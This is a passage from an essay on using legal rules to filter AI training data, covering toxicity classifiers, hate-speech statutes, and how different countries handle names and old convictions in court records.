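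Even simple programs can pick up the distinction if the text contains clear cues. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested several on 144 sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half used a misogynist slur and half condemned it. The same marker replaced the slur in every sentence, so the programs had to rely on phrases such as "mat bolo" (don't say it) and "galat" (wrong). The best program flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences. Court opinions are full of similar cues, such as "the plaintiff alleges" and citations to the evidence, so mention may be easier for a filter to recognise there than on social media.

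The confusion may also matter less in ordinary web text than in these tests. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed quoted passages from real counterspeech, replaced common slurs with the word "person", and scored it again. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that much of the counterspeech was itself rude. Quoted language matters more in court records, where discrimination cases often depend on exactly what someone said.

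Filters that developers use have a related fault in that they react to words about identity. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers on web sentences that mentioned people's gender or origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms used to filter the C4 corpus caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The team also had two linguistics students review 500 sentences, a sample chosen to include many on which the filters disagreed. The students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they reviewed, but they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.46), so a filter could hardly have matched both of them.

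*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), an earlier comparison of filters, shows how much the choice matters. The same list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women in a web sample and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men, while Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% for both groups. Two developers could each report filtering toxic text even though one had deleted more than 20 times as much as the other.

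### The end of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data. They found that Jigsaw had retrained it without always telling users. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore flagged different text in different years. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the 2022 tests on Supreme Court opinions with the same tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that others can at least compare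 new classifiers with it.

Developers often used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the finished model, which hides Perspective's errors. If it wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect, the model rarely produces it, and Perspective then gives the model a good score.

The alternatives also have problems. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so it can't apply the courts' distinction. Newer programs such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy as part of the prompt. A developer could give them the courts' rule in a few sentences and revise it when the results looked wrong. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this lets whoever writes the prompt define toxicity. Using a public rule would at least give other people a definition they could challenge.

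### What filtering does to the model

Recent experiments complicate the assumption behind any toxicity filter, which is that removing abusive text makes a model better behaved. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) trained small models, with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table compares a model trained only on the clean text with one trained on 10% 4chan text, using prompts about minority groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

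| Treatment after training | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering (shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes) | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after any of the three treatments. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, which makes it hard to suppress toxicity without damaging those ideas. Steering helped less when more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

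These models were tiny by current standards, and Perspective graded their output, with all the faults described above. But other work suggests the same conclusion. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats kept a model ignorant of the subject even when people tried to retrain it, while filtering toxic text gave no comparable protection. The paper tentatively suggests that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, whereas it can't reveal a fact it never learned. If that is right, filtering is much better suited to private facts, such as account numbers, than to insults, which are a form of behaviour.

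How much text a filter removes may matter too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing individual tokens about an unwanted subject with removing whole documents. After token filtering, the models responded better to later training on how to handle that subject. The experiments did not concern toxicity, so they only indirectly support masking a slur and keeping the opinion around it.

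*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further and reports that a large enough model, trained for long enough, does best with no filtering at all. That result concerns quality filters and how well models learn, not whether they insult anyone. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a toxicity filter does more good than harm. This makes the courts' rule look fairly good, since it removes less than a word list does and keeps the quotations from which a model can learn what abuse is.

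### Racial covenants in California deeds

California's property records show a third option besides deleting offensive text and leaving it alone. A racial covenant is a clause in a deed that bars people of certain races from buying or occupying a home. The Supreme Court made racial covenants unenforceable in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but home buyers still find them in old deeds.

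A 2021 California law, AB 1466, requires every county to find and redact discriminatory clauses in property deeds. The county records a new version of the deed without the clause and keeps the original. Home buyers no longer receive a document that says their family may not live there, and historians can still study who wrote such clauses and where.

Racial covenants are hard to find in property deeds. Santa Clara County alone has more than 24 million deed documents. A search for racial terms would flag every seller named White or Black, and poor scans hide some of the words. In 2024 Stanford University's RegLab, which works with government agencies on uses of AI, announced that it had trained an open language model to find the covenants for the county. The team included Peter Henderson, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, who had all worked on the Pile of Law. They estimated that the model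 saved 86,500 hours of reading and cost less than 2% as much to run as a comparable commercial model. County lawyers still review the covenants before anyone redacts them. The results suggest that by 1950 covenants applied to one in four properties in the county.

The project met the 2022 paper's goal by using a program to apply a legal rule about offensive text to millions of documents. This was easier than filtering the web because the statute defines its target precisely, the clauses follow standard wording, and a lawyer checks the output. A covenant in a deed also always uses the offensive language rather than mentioning it, because the deed itself imposes the restriction. AB 1466 does not cover court opinions, which only mention a covenant when they quote it.

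Developers could copy the arrangement by training a general model on the redacted text and storing the original for research. The original is useful because the Stanford team needed real covenants to train its model to detect them.

### Hate-speech laws as definitions

Conduct rules bind only judges and lawyers, while hate-speech laws apply to everyone. But countries disagree about whether to have hate-speech laws, which makes them a difficult source of definitions for web text.

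The United States has no general law against hate speech, because the First Amendment protects most of it. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to provoke imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. It may also punish genuine threats. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected protesters who carried anti-gay signs near a soldier's funeral.

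Section 130 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence to incite hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or to attack its members' human dignity by insulting or maligning them, in a way that could disturb the public peace. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section also prohibits public denial of the Holocaust. For that and several related offences, it exempts material that serves purposes such as art, research, teaching or reporting on history, which is a version of the distinction between using such speech and mentioning it.

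| Text on a public website | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A call to drive a religious minority out of the country because they are "vermin" | Usually protected | Probably an offence |
| An article denying the Holocaust | Protected | An offence if it could disturb the public peace |
| A history lesson that quotes the article to refute it | Protected | Exempt |

A filter based on US criminal law would remove almost nothing, while one based on Germany's section 130 would remove a recognisable category of text and keep material that teaches history. The German rule has been through a legislature and the courts, so it has the public scrutiny that Henderson and colleagues value. But an American developer who adopted it would be deleting speech that the US Constitution protects from the government. A private company is free to do that, though it could not claim to be following US law.

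In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2022), Frederike Zufall and colleagues tried to turn one such law, the European Union's minimum standard for criminal hate speech, into a classifier. They broke the legal test into simpler questions, chiefly whether a post concerned a protected group and whether it incited hatred or violence against that group. People without legal training could then label posts consistently. A program that learned the two questions separately did better than one that directly predicted whether a post was punishable, and its answers were easier to check.

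*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), by Chu Fei Luo and colleagues, had legal experts label posts against 11 legal definitions, then gave language models those definitions in the prompt. Florian Ludwig, Torsten Zesch and Zufall tried something similar with section 130 in 2025, giving models legal knowledge that ranged from general constitutional principles to concrete guidance on the offence. The models did markedly worse than legal experts whichever kind they were given. With concrete guidance, they were reasonably good at recognising protected groups but struggled to decide whether a post targeted those groups in a way the statute forbids.

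The Supreme Court sentences revealed the same difficulty in 2022. Programs can fairly easily identify which group a text is about, but are much worse at identifying whether the writer is attacking the group, defending it or quoting someone else. A developer can learn from a statute which of these matters, and the EU experiment suggests that splitting the question helps. A criminal law also sets a high threshold because the penalty is prison. A developer who used section 130 as the whole standard would keep a lot of abuse that falls short of incitement, including most insults between individuals, which German law treats as a separate and lesser offence.

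## Where do countries disagree about naming people in court records?

American and German law differ on naming people in court records at least as much as they differ on hate speech. In 2022 Henderson and colleagues compared the disclosure rules of four countries and summed up each in a few words. The table lists their entries for adults and compares them with the statutes and current practice.

| Courts | Names in civil judgments | Names in criminal cases | Is the 2022 entry right? |
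|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Public | Public, and almost never removed later | Yes, but state courts try most criminal cases |
| Germany | Removed | Confidential three to five years after the sentence ends | Right about judgments, wrong about convictions |
| China | Public, with exceptions | Public since 2016 | Right about the written rules, out of date about practice |
| Canada | Public, with rare exceptions | Public, but people can have them sealed after good behaviour | Partly, because this "sealing" does not affect published judgments |

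Two of the comparison's citations are also wrong. It cites section 174 of the Courts Constitution Act for German judgments, though that section deals with closing hearings to the public, and it cites a bankruptcy rule for US criminal filings. The US entry is accurate for federal courts, but about a dozen states now have laws that automatically seal some old convictions, so the US rule depends on which court heard the case.

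### German judgments and the criminal register

German hearings are generally open, so anyone in the courtroom can hear a defendant's name. The court removes the name only when it publishes the judgment, usually replacing it with an initial or a role such as "the defendant". This practice rests mainly on case law. In 1997 the Federal Administrative Court held that courts must publish decisions of public interest and anonymise them first. The published judgment keeps the date, docket number and facts, so the result is often closer to pseudonymisation than anonymisation.

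Convictions follow separate rules, and the 2022 entry misdescribes them. Germany's central criminal register was never open to the public. Under the *Act on the Central Criminal Register and the Educative Measures Register*, which the government's law website Gesetze im Internet publishes in English, people can request a certificate of good conduct about themselves, for example to show an employer. Some light penalties never appear on it if the person has no other entry. Other convictions drop off after a fixed period:

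| Type of conviction | Time until it leaves the certificate |
|---|---|
| Larger fines, and suspended prison sentences of up to one year with no other prison sentence on the register | 3 years |
| Most longer prison sentences | 5 years plus the length of the sentence |
| Listed sexual offences with a prison sentence of more than one year | 10 years plus the length of the sentence |

The period runs from the date of the first judgment, whereas in the 2022 comparison it runs from the end of the sentence. *Drucksache 19/18019* (2020), a paper from the German parliament (Bundestag), explains that the lighter the penalty, the more a convicted person's interest in rehabilitation outweighs other people's interest in knowing about the conviction.

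A conviction that has left the certificate stays in the register, and courts, prosecutors, the police and the offices that issue gun licences can still see it. The register deletes it later. If the person went to prison for more than a year, this usually happens after 15 years plus the length of the sentence, counted from the date of the judgment. Once it is deleted, the law generally forbids anyone to use the conviction against the person in legal dealings.

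These periods do not bind newspaper archives. In 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for a man convicted of murder in 1982, whose full name still appeared in old articles that the magazine *Der Spiegel* had put online. It held that the lower court should have considered whether the magazine could keep the articles but stop them from appearing in searches for his name. A developer applying German law to old convictions therefore has two sets of periods for official records and a case-by-case balancing test for everything else.

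### Canada's open courts

Canadian courts start from openness, and the person who wants secrecy has to justify it. The leading case is *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021), from the Supreme Court of Canada. After a prominent couple died in their home in what police were investigating as homicides, the trustees of their estates asked a judge to seal the probate files, which deal with inheritance. The judge agreed, but a *Toronto Star* reporter challenged the order and won. Anyone who asks a court to limit openness must now show three things:

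1. Openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest.
2. The order is necessary, because reasonable alternatives would not prevent that risk.
3. The benefits of the order outweigh its negative effects.

The justices held that privacy meets the first requirement only when disclosure threatens a person's dignity by exposing their "biographical core", meaning intimate facts about who they are or what they have lived through. Embarrassment or distress is usually not enough. Sexual assault is one of their examples, so Maria Keller would have a good argument. The trustees lost because the probate files revealed nothing so private and their fear of violence was speculative.

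Under the Canadian test, the seriousness of the risk can depend on how far the information has already spread. The US federal rule on birth dates applies regardless of how far a date has spread. A filter that copied the Canadian test would therefore need information about what else was already online about a person.

In Canada, most people convicted of sexual offences against children cannot have their criminal records suspended, although the 2022 comparison describes all Canadian criminal records as eligible. Others can apply five years after completing a sentence for a summary (less serious) offence, or ten years after completing one for an indictable offence. A suspension keeps the conviction out of ordinary searches of the federal police database, but it does not remove the person's name from a judgment a court has already published.

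### China's shrinking archive

Chinese rules from 2016 required courts to post most judgments on a national website, China Judgments Online, with the parties' names. The rules excluded juvenile crime, divorces and most cases settled by mediation. Henderson and colleagues described a rule "emerging in China" that criminal cases would stay on the public record, as they do in US federal courts.

By 2022 Chinese courts were already posting fewer documents online. The Supreme People's Court said the number fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.11 million for most of 2023, according to a translation in Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. The fall was steepest in criminal cases. A scholar roughly estimated that about 76% of criminal judgments from 2018 were on the site but only 8% of those from 2022, the South China Morning Post reported. Courts posted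 more in 2024, adding over 8.1 million documents in the first 11 months, up 67.3% on a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024).

Researchers have trouble measuring what is missing because individual courts do not systematically publish their caseloads. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, describe a way around this. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order, so the numbers on published judgments reveal roughly how many cases there were. The standard estimate is

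N = m + m/k − 1

where m is the highest case number found online and k is the number of judgments found. If a division has 40 judgments online and the highest number is 120, it probably heard about 122 cases and published a third of them. Statisticians used the same method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. The researchers checked their results against 110 totals gathered by hand, and the median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. Between 2013 and 2018, courts published about 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases.

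Courts have also withdrawn judgments after posting them, including more than 600,000 criminal judgments between 2020 and 2021. Wu and Yang describe these deletions as somewhat ad hoc rather than systematically political. Other removals look more deliberate. Firstpost reported the removal of rulings on the death penalty, national security and "picking quarrels", a charge the authorities often bring against government critics. Verdicts on human trafficking disappeared after a video of a woman chained in a shed caused a public outcry.

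The Supreme People's Court cited privacy and security risks among its reasons for changing the site, according to The East is Read's *China's law experts' online judgement publication discussion*. Privacy is a real concern in such a large archive, but the pattern of removals shows it was not the only one. A developer who finds a judgment missing cannot tell whether the court was protecting a person or the government.

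Some local courts had even begun hiding judges' names and case numbers, which would prevent the estimates described above. In January 2026 the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026).

### Rules about access and reuse

The 2022 comparison is mostly about whether the public can see a name. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Gray and van Eechoud, 2015) advises governments to decide separately who may see public data and what people may do with it. It concludes that governments should generally not release personal information as fully open data, which anyone may use for any purpose, and that releasing it with limits on access or reuse can preserve some of the benefits of open data. Several courts outside the original four countries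 use such limits, or distinguish more finely among the people named in a judgment.

Dutch courts replace private people's names with labels such as "[suspect]" in published judgments, but normally leave in the names of companies, judges and lawyers. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court removes parties' names from the decisions it puts online. For 30 days, however, visitors to the court building can read the outcome of each case with the names included. This lets the public check the court's work without creating a permanent, searchable record of the names.

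The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, by contrast, names applicants unless they ask for anonymity and give reasons. So a German whose name never appeared in a published judgment at home can find it in the title of a Strasbourg case a few years later.

France restricts what people do with judges' names. A 2019 law requires courts to remove the names of parties and other private people before publication, but judges' names usually stay. The law forbids anyone to reuse those names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how particular judges behave, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. A text filter cannot fully reproduce this rule, because the offence depends on how the names are used. A developer could mask the judges' names, which French law does not require, or try to stop the finished model from profiling judges.

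Japan has designed a system specifically for reuse. The *Act to Promote the Utilization of Electronic Civil Court Information* (2025), in the government's Japanese Law Translation database, lets the justice minister choose one non-profit corporation to receive judgments in civil and administrative cases from the Supreme Court. It works as follows:

1. The corporation deletes or replaces names, birth dates, identification codes and other identifying details, except those of judges and others whom disclosure is unlikely to harm.
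2. It supplies the results to users under contract, for a fee, and may refuse a customer only for reasons such as a false statement in the application.
3. It must not try to identify people by comparing the processed judgments with other information.
4. Staff who pass on or misuse the original details for gain face up to a year in prison.

The ban on identifying people binds the corporation, so its customers would face similar limits only if their contracts imposed them. An expert panel called for the database in 2024, partly to allow large-scale data analysis, and the justice ministry hoped to launch it in fiscal 2026, according to The Japan Times (2024). Japan's courts began handling civil cases entirely online in May 2026 (Jiji Press, *Japan Introduces Fully Digital Civil Litigation System*, 2026), so the judgments now exist in a suitable form.

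Of these systems, Japan's comes closest to what an AI developer needs because it provides a large, consistent collection under published rules. But it leaves out criminal cases, where naming people does the most harm.

### Sweden's limits on bulk requests

Swedish courts treat a request for one criminal judgment differently from a request for thousands. Criminal judgments are generally public, and anyone can ask for a copy. The files can include names, addresses, personal identity numbers, and details about victims and witnesses. Courts used to release judgments in bulk as readily as single copies, and companies built searchable databases from them.

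That changed when Siren, a news agency, asked an appeals court for a large set of judgments, indictments and case registers. In *Decision Ä 3457-24* (2025), the Swedish Supreme Court applied an unusual secrecy rule that depends on what the recipient will probably do with the information. Parliament first adopted a rule of this kind in 1973, partly because it feared people would build new registers from existing ones. The Rhode Island judges who restricted access to divorce records in 1893 took a similar view.

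The GDPR has special limits on data about criminal convictions. Sweden's parliament had meant to exempt media with constitutional protection from the GDPR, but a majority of the court held that EU law did not allow the large-scale release of criminal judgments into databases with almost no privacy safeguards. Siren got its files and may use the names in news stories. But it may not give the public or paying customers documents that reveal people's names, identity numbers or addresses, or let them search for documents in a way that reveals those details.

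Three of the seven justices dissented, and two of them would have given Siren the files without conditions. Their argument was serious, because EU law leaves each country to reconcile privacy with free expression, and several other countries also exempt journalism broadly.

Two rulings in 2026 clarified Sweden's position. The legal database Qura had asked for nearly all the judgments and final decisions that one appeals court had issued over about two years. In *Sekretess vid en omfattande begäran avseende olika typer av domar och beslut* (2026), the Swedish Supreme Court let Qura have the criminal files on condition that it did not pass them on or make them searchable for others. The court set no conditions on files with other sensitive information, such as health details, because the GDPR already governs how Qura publishes them and nothing suggested that Qura would break it.

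A month later, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Swedish company that charged people to search for convictions by name. A man convicted in 2011 had asked the company to erase his data and later sued for damages. The judges held that putting convictions online for payment is not, in principle, journalism, so Sweden cannot leave people like him with only a defamation claim.

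A company assembling a training corpus would want judgments in bulk, as Siren and Qura did, but it could not claim to be a news agency, so it would probably get less than they did.

### What nearly all countries share

Henderson and colleagues found that nearly every jurisdiction in their comparison protected the identities of minors, and that none normally allowed courts to publish account numbers, identity numbers or dates of birth. The same is mostly true of a larger group of countries. China's 2016 rules tell courts to delete identity and bank account numbers, and the Canadian Judicial Council recommends leaving similar details out of judgments.

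Sweden is the clearest exception. Its courts give out criminal files on request, and these include personal identity numbers, which begin with the holder's date of birth. Among the smaller exceptions, US federal filings can still show a birth year and the last four digits of an account number, European Court of Human Rights judgments usually give the applicant's year of birth, and some US states leave juvenile criminal records open to the public.

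Despite these differences, a developer can remove children's names, full birth dates, and account and identity numbers from any country's text without breaking another country's rule. Swedish law, for example, gives people access to files that contain identity numbers, but it does not require anyone who reuses the text to keep them.

On other questions, countries give opposite answers.

| Question | More open | More protective |
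|---|---|---|
| Do published judgments name adult parties? | United States, Canada, China, European Court of Human Rights | Germany, Netherlands, Switzerland, France |
| Do old convictions leave the official record? | US federal courts: almost never | Germany: automatically. Canada: on application |
| Can anyone collect judgments in bulk with the names included? | United States: largely yes | Sweden: only on conditions, for criminal cases. Japan: only without names, for civil cases |

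A country can also be open on one question and protective on another. Swedish courts give anyone who asks a judgment with names included, which a German court would not publish, but Sweden restricts the bulk collections of court records that American websites offer freely.

### One fraud conviction in four countries

Suppose a court convicted Martin Vogel, an invented bookkeeper, of a large fraud in December 2018 and sentenced him to two years in prison. He started his sentence immediately and served all of it, so it ended in December 2020, six years ago.

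| Country | Can the public read a judgment that names him? | Has the conviction left his official record? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal court) | Yes, indefinitely | No |
| Canada | Yes | No, he can first apply for a suspension in December 2030 |
| Germany | No, the published version never named him | It left his certificate in December 2025 but stays in the register until about December 2035 |
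| Sweden | Yes, on request to the court | No, it stays in the police register until December 2030 |

The German dates come from adding his two-year sentence to the five-year and 15-year periods, counting from the judgment. The 2022 comparison would also give December 2025, but only because he went to prison immediately. If he had started his sentence a year later, that date would be wrong by a year.

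Suppose a web page accurately states that "Martin Vogel was convicted of fraud in 2018". In the United States, he has almost no legal way to get the sentence removed. In Canada, even a record suspension would leave it in place. In Germany, a judge might weigh how serious the fraud was, how much time has passed and whether he is a public figure. In Sweden, he could demand erasure from a company that sells conviction searches, but a newspaper would have much stronger protection.

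### Choosing a rule for a worldwide corpus

A web corpus contains pages from all four countries, and the text usually doesn't show which rule should apply. A developer could choose a rule in at least four ways.

Under the strictest rule, the developer would remove every private person's name from legal text, as German courts do. This would protect Vogel. German lawyers lose little, because they cite cases by court, date and docket number, but American precedents such as *Loving v. Virginia* would lose the names lawyers know them by. Some courts provide substitutes. The Swedish Supreme Court gives its decisions nicknames such as "Qura's request", and since 2023 the EU's Court of Justice has given many cases fictitious names. These names work because lawyers use them when they cite the cases. Lawyers would not use names that a developer made up for American precedents.

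Countries are also strict about different things. Chinese courts have withdrawn rulings on the death penalty and national security, so a developer who followed the most restrictive practice on every point would have to drop such rulings, and a filter meant to protect privacy would spread censorship.

The US court rules that Henderson and colleagues recommend as a minimum would improve on Swedish practice by deleting most of each identity number. But for old convictions, they are hardly different from having no rule. They leave Vogel's name next to his conviction permanently, even if he has never been to the United States and the court that convicted him removed his name.

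Under **the rule of the place of publication**, the developer keeps whatever the publishing court chose to print, as the Pile of Law largely does. The corpus then includes *Loving* under that name and the German judgment in Vogel's case without his name. This respects each country's decision, but it works only for documents that come directly from a court. News stories, blogs and copies of judgments make up far more of the web.

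Copies can also defeat the original court's protections. CanLII, the main free collection of Canadian judgments, stops search engines from indexing its cases. Globe24h, a website run from Romania, copied Canadian decisions, let search engines index them and charged people who wanted their names removed quickly. In 2017 Canada's Federal Court held that the site had broken Canadian privacy law and ordered its operator to take the decisions down. A developer who treated Romania as the place of publication would have applied the wrong country's rule. Conditions like Siren's have the same weakness, because they bind the recipient but don't appear in the text.

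**Applying the rule of the person's home country** would match what people expect, since Vogel probably knows roughly how his own country treats old convictions. But the developer would have to find out where everyone in the corpus lives, and so collect more personal information than the text contains. A program that guessed from names would treat an American called Vogel as a German, so people's privacy would depend on their apparent ancestry. The rule could also produce odd results. If Vogel and an American partner had defrauded customers in Texas, a filter would hide Vogel's name and print his partner's in the same document.

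For court collections with a known source, the place of publication is the best of the four rules. The court has considered the interests involved, and the developer can record the court and follow later changes to that court's rules. The place of publication is much less useful for ordinary web pages, but the other three rules are too blunt or too intrusive to use there instead.

On those pages, a developer could remove the details that nearly all countries protect and then consider how much a model needs each remaining name. A model needs Earl Warren's name to explain American law, but it would lose almost nothing if the developer masked the names of private people next to old convictions, such as Martin Vogel's next to his fraud conviction. This masking would be difficult because a program would have to work out who is a private person and how old the conviction is, and the court-trained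 classifiers tested so far are not accurate enough for such rare cases.

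## Does lawful publication make a record fit for training?

Judges let the public read names and evidence so that people can check how the courts work, and most of the rules date from a time when checking meant asking a clerk for a paper file. Anyone who wanted to read Maria Keller's complaint on paper would have had to know that it existed and travel to the courthouse. If a model learns from the complaint, people with no interest in the court can ask about her from anywhere. A developer who keeps everything a court published is therefore assuming that a narrower decision also covers training a language model.

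This is the most serious objection to borrowing disclosure rules, because it applies even where courts follow those rules perfectly.

### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity, the privacy of records that are hard to find, entered US law through the Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A state commission had said that organised crime figures dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the men after they died but refused to release any on the fourth, Charles Medico. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the lawsuit began in 1979 and took ten years.

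The journalists requested Medico's "rap sheet", a summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. The FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people. Most of the events in them had happened in public and were recorded in some court's files, so the journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect.

All nine justices ruled against them. The majority rejected this "cramped notion of personal privacy". It saw a vast difference between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. It also noted that 47 states restricted access to such summaries, even though the individual events were on the public record.

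The justices then reasoned that the Freedom of Information Act exists to let citizens know "what their government is up to", and that Medico's rap sheet would have revealed nothing about how the FBI did its job. The journalists' reasons for asking made no difference, because under the Act any record that goes to a reporter must also go to any neighbour or employer who asks for it.

A pretraining corpus is also a compilation, and a far larger one than a rap sheet. But a rap sheet lists everything under a person's name, and a model is usually much worse at retrieving information by name. In the Hubble experiments, for example, prompting with a name alone drew out far fewer details than prompting with the surrounding text. A court file that appears once in a corpus probably keeps most of its obscurity, while a case that many websites retell may lose it. Filtering a corpus also doesn't stop chatbots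 from finding a record through web search.

The decision is also limited to interpreting a statute about what federal agencies must release, and a footnote distinguishes that from the question of whether someone can sue over publication. It doesn't forbid a company to compile records it obtained lawfully.

Legal scholars have since asked what courts should do now that their records are online. Hood and Nissenbaum (2013), in *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, note that information in paper files spread less widely and was harder to search and easier to erase. Ardia, in *Privacy and Court Records*, would make litigants, rather than court staff, responsible for balancing transparency and privacy. Bailey and Burkell, writing in the *Ottawa Law Review*, would restore some of the difficulty of getting access. They argue that open online access to personal details about parties and witnesses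 endangers privacy and adds little to transparency or access to justice.

### Information and the setting it came from

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the basis for some of the HIPAA experiments mentioned earlier, offers a more general account of what goes wrong when a record moves from one setting to another. Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that every setting has norms about information, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks them.

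The norms are of two kinds. Norms of appropriateness concern what people may reveal in a setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example that patients may properly tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution concern where the information may go next. The doctor may discuss the condition with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

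*Trojan Horse* describes the older position in American law as almost "anything goes" once a person had made information available to a third party. In *Privacy of Public Data*, Martin and Nissenbaum challenge the habit of sorting information into private and public and leaving the public part unprotected. They argue that the type of information is only one of several things that shape people's expectations. Some information is also public by accident. According to *Position*, a single Common Crawl archive from December 2024 contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys.

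Later versions of the theory use five elements to describe a flow of information. The table applies them to Maria Keller's fictional complaint, assuming that the court let the public read it with her own name on it.

| Element | Reading the complaint at the courthouse | Training a general chatbot on it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maria Keller | Maria Keller |
| Type of information | An allegation of sexual assault | An allegation of sexual assault |
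| Sender | The court | A company that copied the file |
| Recipient | Somebody interested in the case | Potentially anyone who uses the chatbot |
| Terms | She discloses it in order to sue, and the public reads it to check the court | The company uses it to build a product |

The words are identical in both columns, but the last three elements differ, so the court's decision to publish doesn't settle whether the second flow is acceptable.

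Nissenbaum's theory doesn't settle the question either. Under it, a break with existing norms is a warning, but a new practice may still be justified if it serves the setting's purposes better than the old one did. A program that helps tenants understand eviction rulings could pass that test. A general chatbot is harder to judge because it serves many settings at once and people haven't yet agreed on norms for training.

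### The website that sold removals

Canada's Federal Court decided a very similar question in *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), a case against a Romanian website. Its owner, Sebastian Radulescu, began republishing Canadian court and tribunal decisions in July 2013, many of which he had downloaded in bulk from CanLII.

Anyone could already find the same decisions by searching CanLII's site. But Radulescu's copies also appeared in search engines, so an employer or neighbour who searched a person's name on Google could come across that person's divorce, bankruptcy or immigration case without looking for it. One complaint concerned the immigration case of a woman with HIV. Canada's privacy commissioner received 49 complaints about Radulescu's site, and CanLII received more than 150.

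The complainants generally understood that courts publish decisions. They objected to the casual searches, and even more to the fees. At first, removal within 72 hours cost 19 euros, while free removal took 180 days. Radulescu later offered a 12-hour service for 120 euros. Each payment covered one decision, so people had to pay again to remove an earlier ruling or a translation. When CanLII told Radulescu that posting one decision broke a court order protecting the parties' names, he replied with his removal procedure and the fee.

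A.T., a man from Calgary, had a dispute with a former employer that went to Alberta's labour board. In June 2014 he found the board's decision through Google, and he came to believe that he had lost at least one job because of it. He objected to how easily people could find the decision, not to the board's publishing it. A person named in a training corpus might make the same objection.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2015) investigated and found that the site had broken federal privacy law. A.T. then went to court, where Justice Richard Mosley reasoned as follows:

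1. Canadian law applied to the Romanian site because the decisions came from Canada, the site targeted Canadians and the harm happened there.
2. The site was not journalism. It added no commentary or analysis, and the decisions were already free to read elsewhere.
3. A reasonable person would not consider its purposes appropriate. The Canadian Judicial Council advises courts to keep judgments out of search engines so that nobody finds them unintentionally, and the site defeated that protection.
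4. The exception for public court records did not apply. It allows a company to use personal information without consent only if the use relates "directly to the purpose for which the information appears in the record". Courts publish names for the sake of open justice, and Radulescu was exploiting them for money. The judge added that such a site might discourage people from going to court at all.

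Mosley ordered Radulescu to take down the decisions that contained personal information, stop copying them unlawfully and pay A.T. $5,000 in damages. He worried that he could not enforce the order in Romania, but thought it might help persuade search engines to drop the links. Brown, a privacy lawyer who commented about a month later, found nothing groundbreaking in the decision and noted that the site appeared to be offline.

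### What the ruling would mean for a developer

The fourth step would cause developers the most trouble. To rely on the public-records exception, a developer would have to show that training relates directly to open justice. The maker of a tool for finding and explaining case law could argue this with some confidence, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could not. If no exception applied, the developer would need consent, which nobody can collect from everyone named in a country's judgments.

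Under the first step, a developer could not easily avoid Canadian law by moving abroad. A developer in California who downloaded Canadian decisions and sold a chatbot to Canadians would have at least as strong a connection to Canada as Radulescu had.

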